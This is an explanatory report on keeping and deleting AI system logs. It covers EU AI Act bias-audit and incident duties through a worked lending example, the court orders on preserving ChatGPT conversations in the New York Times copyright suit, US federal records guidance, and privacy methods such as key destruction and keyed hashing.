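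According to Orrick, the safeguards require an organisation to consider first whether other data or artificial data would do. If not, it must replace names with codes, restrict access, limit sharing and delete the sensitive data in good time. The amendment creates no new duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to do so under the original Act, but the amendment only gives deployers permission, which they can leave unused if they would prefer not to know about bias.

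After an organisation deletes applicants' ethnic origins under the deletion rule, nobody can repeat its bias audit. Its audit trail therefore needs to include the number of people in each group, the number approved, the number whose origin was unknown, the method of collection and the exact calculation. The organisation should also record why other data would not have been enough, since a regulator may ask.

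### Following two findings into the files

Suppose a European lender puts the same loan-screening system into service in January 2028, when the duties apply. On 10 February an officer raises the concern from the ethics-audit example, that the model copies past decisions. On 1 June an auditor reports that the system has approved 120 of 250 applicants from an ethnic minority (48%) and 1,920 of 3,000 other applicants (64%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

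The officer has raised an ethics concern and the auditor has made a bias finding. Each belongs in several files:

| File | The officer's concern | The bias finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file (Article 9) | Old decisions may influence new ones, and officers may not notice | The system may discriminate by ethnic origin |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A revised account of human oversight, and the test of the model without past decisions | Signed audit report, results by group, model and prompt versions |
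| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Officers decide a random sample before seeing the model's answer | Monthly approval rates by group, and the gap that triggers an investigation |
| Incident report (Article 73) | None for a concern alone | A report if the refusals broke equality law |

The *risk file* records the continuous risk management that Article 9 requires. Providers must deal with known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and once the lender has the officer's written warning, it can hardly claim that the risk was unknown. The entry should state who might be harmed, how likely and severe the harm is, what the remedy is and who accepted any remaining risk. The logging draft takes its definition of harm from CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a separate draft standard that went out for comment in May. The definition includes interference with a person's fundamental rights even if the person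 is unaware of it, so refused applicants count whether or not they complain.

The two entries should refer to each other, because one may explain the other. If the archive comes from years when the lender refused this minority more often, a model that copies old decisions would reproduce the gap. The lender can test this by running the stored applications again without the past decisions. Suppose the model then approves 145 of the 250 minority applicants (58%) and the same 64% of the others, which raises the ratio to 0.91. In that case the archive accounts for much of the gap, and the lender must look for another cause of the rest.

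The test requires the original inputs. A lender that deletes logs after six months would begin losing January's entries in July, so it should suspend deletion as soon as the auditor reports.

The result goes into the technical documentation with its date, the version tested and the signature of the person responsible. The lender should keep the earlier text too, because an authority may ask what the lender knew in February. If the lender permanently removes the past decisions from the model's input, it must decide whether this is a substantial modification and record its reasoning.

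The monitoring plan should turn both findings into routine measurements. The lender could promise to investigate whenever a group's ratio stays below 0.8 for three months. To address the officer's concern, each month it could have officers decide 50 randomly chosen applications before seeing the model's answer. If these decisions differ from the model's far more often than officers normally overturn it, officers are probably deferring to the model when they can see its answer.

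### When a finding becomes an incident

Article 73 requires providers to report only *serious incidents*, so most audit findings do not automatically reach a regulator. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that a link to the system is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

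EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in access to services, so the lender's refusals could qualify. But a ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove a breach, because the groups may differ in income or debt and the lender may have a lawful justification. Suppose the engineers finish their test on 12 June and the lawyers conclude on 20 June that the refusals were probably unlawful. The 15 days end on 16 June if counted from the auditor's report, or on 5 July if counted from the lawyers' opinion. The lender has an obvious motive to prefer the later date, so the file should show when each person received each result. The authority can then judge when the lender knew enough for the 15 days to start.

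Before it informs the authority, the lender must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. But leaving a discriminatory system running would be worse, so the lender could have officers decide applications without it, preserve a copy of the prompt, settings and archive, submit the report and then fix the system. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

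The lender's report would go to a national authority. According to Orrick, under the Omnibus the AI Office instead receives the reports for certain systems, such as those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

The officer's warning would reach the authority only as background to the bias report. If the test had found no copying, the warning might never leave the company, and the Act doesn't require a general register of staff objections. The bank could leave a concern that fits none of the legal categories unrecorded, such as an employee's view that software shouldn't judge people in financial distress, without breaching any of these duties. Companies that want to know about such objections still need the kind of register that an ethics auditor would ask for.

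Applicants would see little of this material. A refused applicant will have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, but the lender doesn't have to publish its risk file or the ratio of 0.75. The lender must investigate the cause of the ratio but can share the results only with the authorities. New York, by contrast, requires employers to publish their ratios but not to explain them.

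## How long to keep logs: the court orders on ChatGPT conversations

The AI Act requires companies to keep some logs for at least six months, while the GDPR lets them keep data that identifies people only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The aims of these rules conflict in chatbot logs, which contain people's medical worries, finances and private letters, any of which can become evidence in a lawsuit.

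The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Other newspapers and groups of authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. The newspapers want to establish how much of their work OpenAI used for training, and how often ChatGPT repeats it to users. To measure how often this happens, they need ChatGPT's *output logs*, the stored conversations.

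### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI deletes temporary chats and any conversation a user asks it to delete. In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to stop these deletions. Wang (2025), the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had not said whether it would do so when the newspapers asked the court again in May. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

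OpenAI replied the next day that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing, because it had kept tens of billions of others.

That argument assumes that deleted chats resemble the ones OpenAI kept. Suppose ChatGPT has a million conversations, 50 of which copy a newspaper's article. Users then delete 100,000 conversations, including 30 of the 50. Someone who searches the remaining 900,000 will find 20 copies, or about two in every 100,000 conversations, when the true rate was five. If users had deleted conversations at random, the rate would have stayed at about five.

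Wang reasoned that deletions might not be random, since a person who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. When OpenAI appealed in June, District Judge Sidney Stein agreed that this was a "permissible inference" about some users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The inference is reasonable but weak, because people delete chats for many other reasons, such as having discussed their health or marriage. Comparing a small random sample of deleted chats with a sample of kept ones would have tested it with far less intrusion. Wang suggested looking for a way to do this, and the court did order a sampling exercise, but the results are blacked out in the newspapers' public account of it.

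The order also came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it couldn't recover chats already deleted. The newspapers had originally wanted a sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. New chats saved under the order were too recent for that sample, so the order could add only older chats that users deleted around the time of the order or later.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty from 26 September 2025, with both sides' agreement. OpenAI must keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains that the newspapers supplied, most of which appear to be news sites. This suits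 the purpose much better than the original order did, because it focuses on accounts that the newspapers had some reason to suspect.

### Twenty million conversations

The second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept. In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses older conversations to save space, and that staff can then search them only by a few details, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

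OpenAI and the newspapers disagreed about who would search the 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to apply agreed search terms and hand over only the matches. The newspapers wanted all the conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. They had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, were likely to be relevant. They later raised the estimate to between 14% and 24%, based on a study that had classed that share of chats as "seeking information". OpenAI objected that asking how to poach an egg is also seeking information, and it was right that the category is far too broad.

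OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't make people anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. The newspapers relied on the court's protective order, which bars their lawyers and experts from disclosing the material or using it commercially. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes the newspapers as saying they had given OpenAI "zero cause for concern" in two years of litigation.

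In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he rejected the proposal to search first and the claim that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy.

OpenAI reasonably argued that the newspapers didn't need to read millions of unrelated chats. But if it had run the search alone, the newspapers couldn't have known what the search missed, such as chats in which ChatGPT paraphrased an article. A neutral expert could have searched the full sample, handed over the matches, and given both sides a few thousand randomly chosen non-matches to check. This would have tested the search and exposed far fewer people's chats.

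### Redactions, replacements and the position in late 2026

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the sample and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

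Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Even a large number of later logs would be poor evidence of what the system did before the filter.

In July, the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that for two years OpenAI said it couldn't search its logs, although it had tools to do so and a set of 78 million conversations already stripped of identifying details. OpenAI had told the court that this set came from the same data as the sample of 20 million conversations and so was not a new source. That doesn't explain why the newspapers had to wait for a sample if OpenAI already had a larger set it could search.

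The newspapers also allege that OpenAI deleted over a million of the 20 million conversations they had chosen and replaced them with others. A processing error led to another 731,402 replacements. The newspapers say the final sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. The claim that OpenAI took no steps to obey the May 2025 order is overstated, because the agreement the newspapers signed in October refers to separate data tables OpenAI had created for that purpose. But those tables were little help if conversations on an agreed list could still disappear. OpenAI could have copied the listed conversations to a protected store on the day it received the list.

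By 2 November 2026 the court had not decided whether OpenAI's copying counts as *fair use*, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the court follows that distinction, the conversations that the newspapers consider under-represented would matter most.

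In the same case, News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs of its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Dana Reyes's lender would probably use such a connection. Like any company that builds on someone else's model, it shouldn't rely on the provider to have a copy of the answer that led to her refusal.

### When an AI conversation becomes an official record

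The court ordered that ordinary users' chats be kept because a few might turn out to be evidence. US federal agencies, by contrast, start from the position that most AI conversations need not be kept. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes a record depends on what staff do with it, such as whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system.

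Suppose a benefits officer asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's 40-page file. If she glances at the summary and then works from the file itself, the agency probably has nothing to keep. If she refuses the claim because of the summary, the summary may be a federal record, in which case the agency can destroy it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The same test applies to prompt and answer histories. An employee who switches on the history to refresh her memory probably has a personal file, but the agency has a record if it captures the same history and uses it in an investigation.

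This rule sensibly limits how much an agency must keep, and it gives weight to whether the officer relied on the AI's output, which a person challenging a decision would care about. But when the chatbot answers, nobody knows yet whether the officer will rely on the answer. The National Archives also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" material left on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude unless staff download or capture it and use it officially. The officer could therefore read the summary on screen, refuse the claim and save nothing. An agency can prevent this by making her attach any AI output she relied on before the system accepts her decision.

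Some AI materials count as *intermediary* records, which an agency may destroy once it has created the next record. A model's first draft might qualify, although California requires its police to keep such drafts. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so a court could still require an agency to keep a draft for a lawsuit.

Neither the US Securities and Exchange Commission nor the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has a retention rule specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Their existing rules on communications, supervision and record-keeping generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA made generative AI a separate topic in its 2026 oversight report.

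*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses which AI outputs firms treat as records. The clearest case is a chatbot's messages to customers, which FINRA treats as communications with the public. An AI output that serves as evidence of a compliance check may also be a record, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. Diana, a lawyer who advises such firms, says most financial institutions are accepting more risk than usual because their legal departments don't want to delay the use of AI. Some keep internal chats for longer in their ordinary office software, without moving them to the tamper-resistant archive used for official records. That preserves the text in case a regulator asks for it, but it also leaves a large store of personal and confidential material that might never be needed.

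### Keeping less without losing the trail

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping whole conversations and deleting all trace of them. Dana Reyes's lender could use several methods together:

| Method | How it works | What a later reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Split storage | The trail holds times, versions and results, while the text sits in a restricted store with its own deletion date | The content, once the lender deletes the text |
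| Redaction | Software removes personal details or replaces them with codes | Any conclusion that depends on the missing words |
| Key destruction | The lender encrypts each applicant's text with a separate key and later destroys the key | All of that text, including the backup copies |
| Legal hold | Staff suspend deletion for records that a dispute may need | Anything deleted before the hold or left outside it |

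Split storage lets engineers trace a fault without reading anyone's finances. After the lender deletes the text, the trail can still show that model version 4 refused an application at 10:12 on 3 March, but not why. Split storage also needs a usable index. OpenAI's compressed logs were searchable by date, but the newspapers needed to find chats by subject. A lender that expects complaints about discrimination should be able to find refusals by model version and reason without opening every file.

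Redaction works better when the software replaces each name with a consistent code, such as "Person 17", than when it blacks names out, because a reviewer can still follow who did what. But redaction can also destroy evidence that a particular case needs. A newspaper article is full of names and places, so a tool that strips them from ChatGPT's answers may make a copied article hard to recognise. Similarly, if the lender's software removed postcodes from the three past cases, an auditor would struggle to check whether the model had treated some neighbourhoods worse.

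If a hash chain contains Reyes's full text, redacting or deleting any of it makes the chain fail its check. Key destruction avoids this. The software encrypts the text before adding it to the chain, and the lender destroys the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted text is then unreadable but unchanged, so the chain still passes. Backups become unreadable too, unless they include the key.

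Each applicant needs a separate key, or deleting Reyes's data would delete everybody else's. The lender should also log every destruction, with the reason and the name of whoever authorised it, because a dishonest manager could use the method to destroy embarrassing files while the chain appeared intact. A waiting period is a useful precaution. OpenAI told the court that it keeps data marked for deletion for 30 days so that staff can go back to it.

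A legal hold has to be applied in the deletion software. If the lender's lawyers email the staff about Reyes's complaint in June but the automatic deletion runs as usual, her records can still be erased. The software should check a list of held records before each run, and the list should cover her inputs, the model's answer, the version history and the encryption key. The list should also give the reason for the hold and a date for reviewing it, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent storage.

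### How a hash can reveal a birth date

Many systems delete personal data but keep a hash of it, so that a reviewer can later check a copy against the hash. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, a person can still guess the data and see whether the hash matches.

Suppose the lender stores the hash of Reyes's birth date. There are only about 36,525 possible dates in the past 100 years, so an intruder could hash all of them on an ordinary laptop in less than a second and find the one that matches. Hashing her birth date together with her income adds little protection. If incomes run up to $200,000 in steps of $100, there are 2,000 incomes for each date, or about 73 million combinations, which the laptop could still hash in minutes.

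Hashing a whole application is safer, because a stranger can't guess all of its text. But a colleague who had seen everything except the applicant's income could still find it by trying the 2,000 possible amounts. So the request hashes in the Brown University software protect privacy only as far as the requests are hard to guess.

A *keyed hash* solves this by adding a secret to the calculation:

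Plain hash = H(birth date)

Keyed hash = H(key ∘ birth date)

The key is a long random number that the lender stores away from the log. An intruder who has the log but not the key can't test any of the 36,525 dates, because she would have to guess the key as well. A random number stored beside each hash would not be enough, since an intruder who copied the log would get both and could still try every date. Software uses a standard method called HMAC, which hashes twice. Joining the key to the data and hashing once can let an attacker forge valid hashes for longer messages.

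Keyed hashes still reveal when two values are the same. If two applications have the same hash for the birth date, the applicants were born on the same day or are the same person. This helps an auditor find repeat applications. For a field with only two values, such as approved or refused, it would be a serious leak, because anyone who knows that the lender approves most applicants could work out which hash stands for "approved". Adding the event number to the calculation makes every hash different, but then the auditor can't link a person's applications without the key.

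With the key, a reviewer can confirm that a copy of Reyes's application is the one the lender logged. If the lender has destroyed the key, she can't check anything, which is the intended result once the retention period has ended. If the lender claims during an investigation to have lost the key, she can't tell whether it was really lost by accident. The lender could give an outside custodian a copy of the key in advance, but not the log, because a custodian with both could guess the birth dates too.
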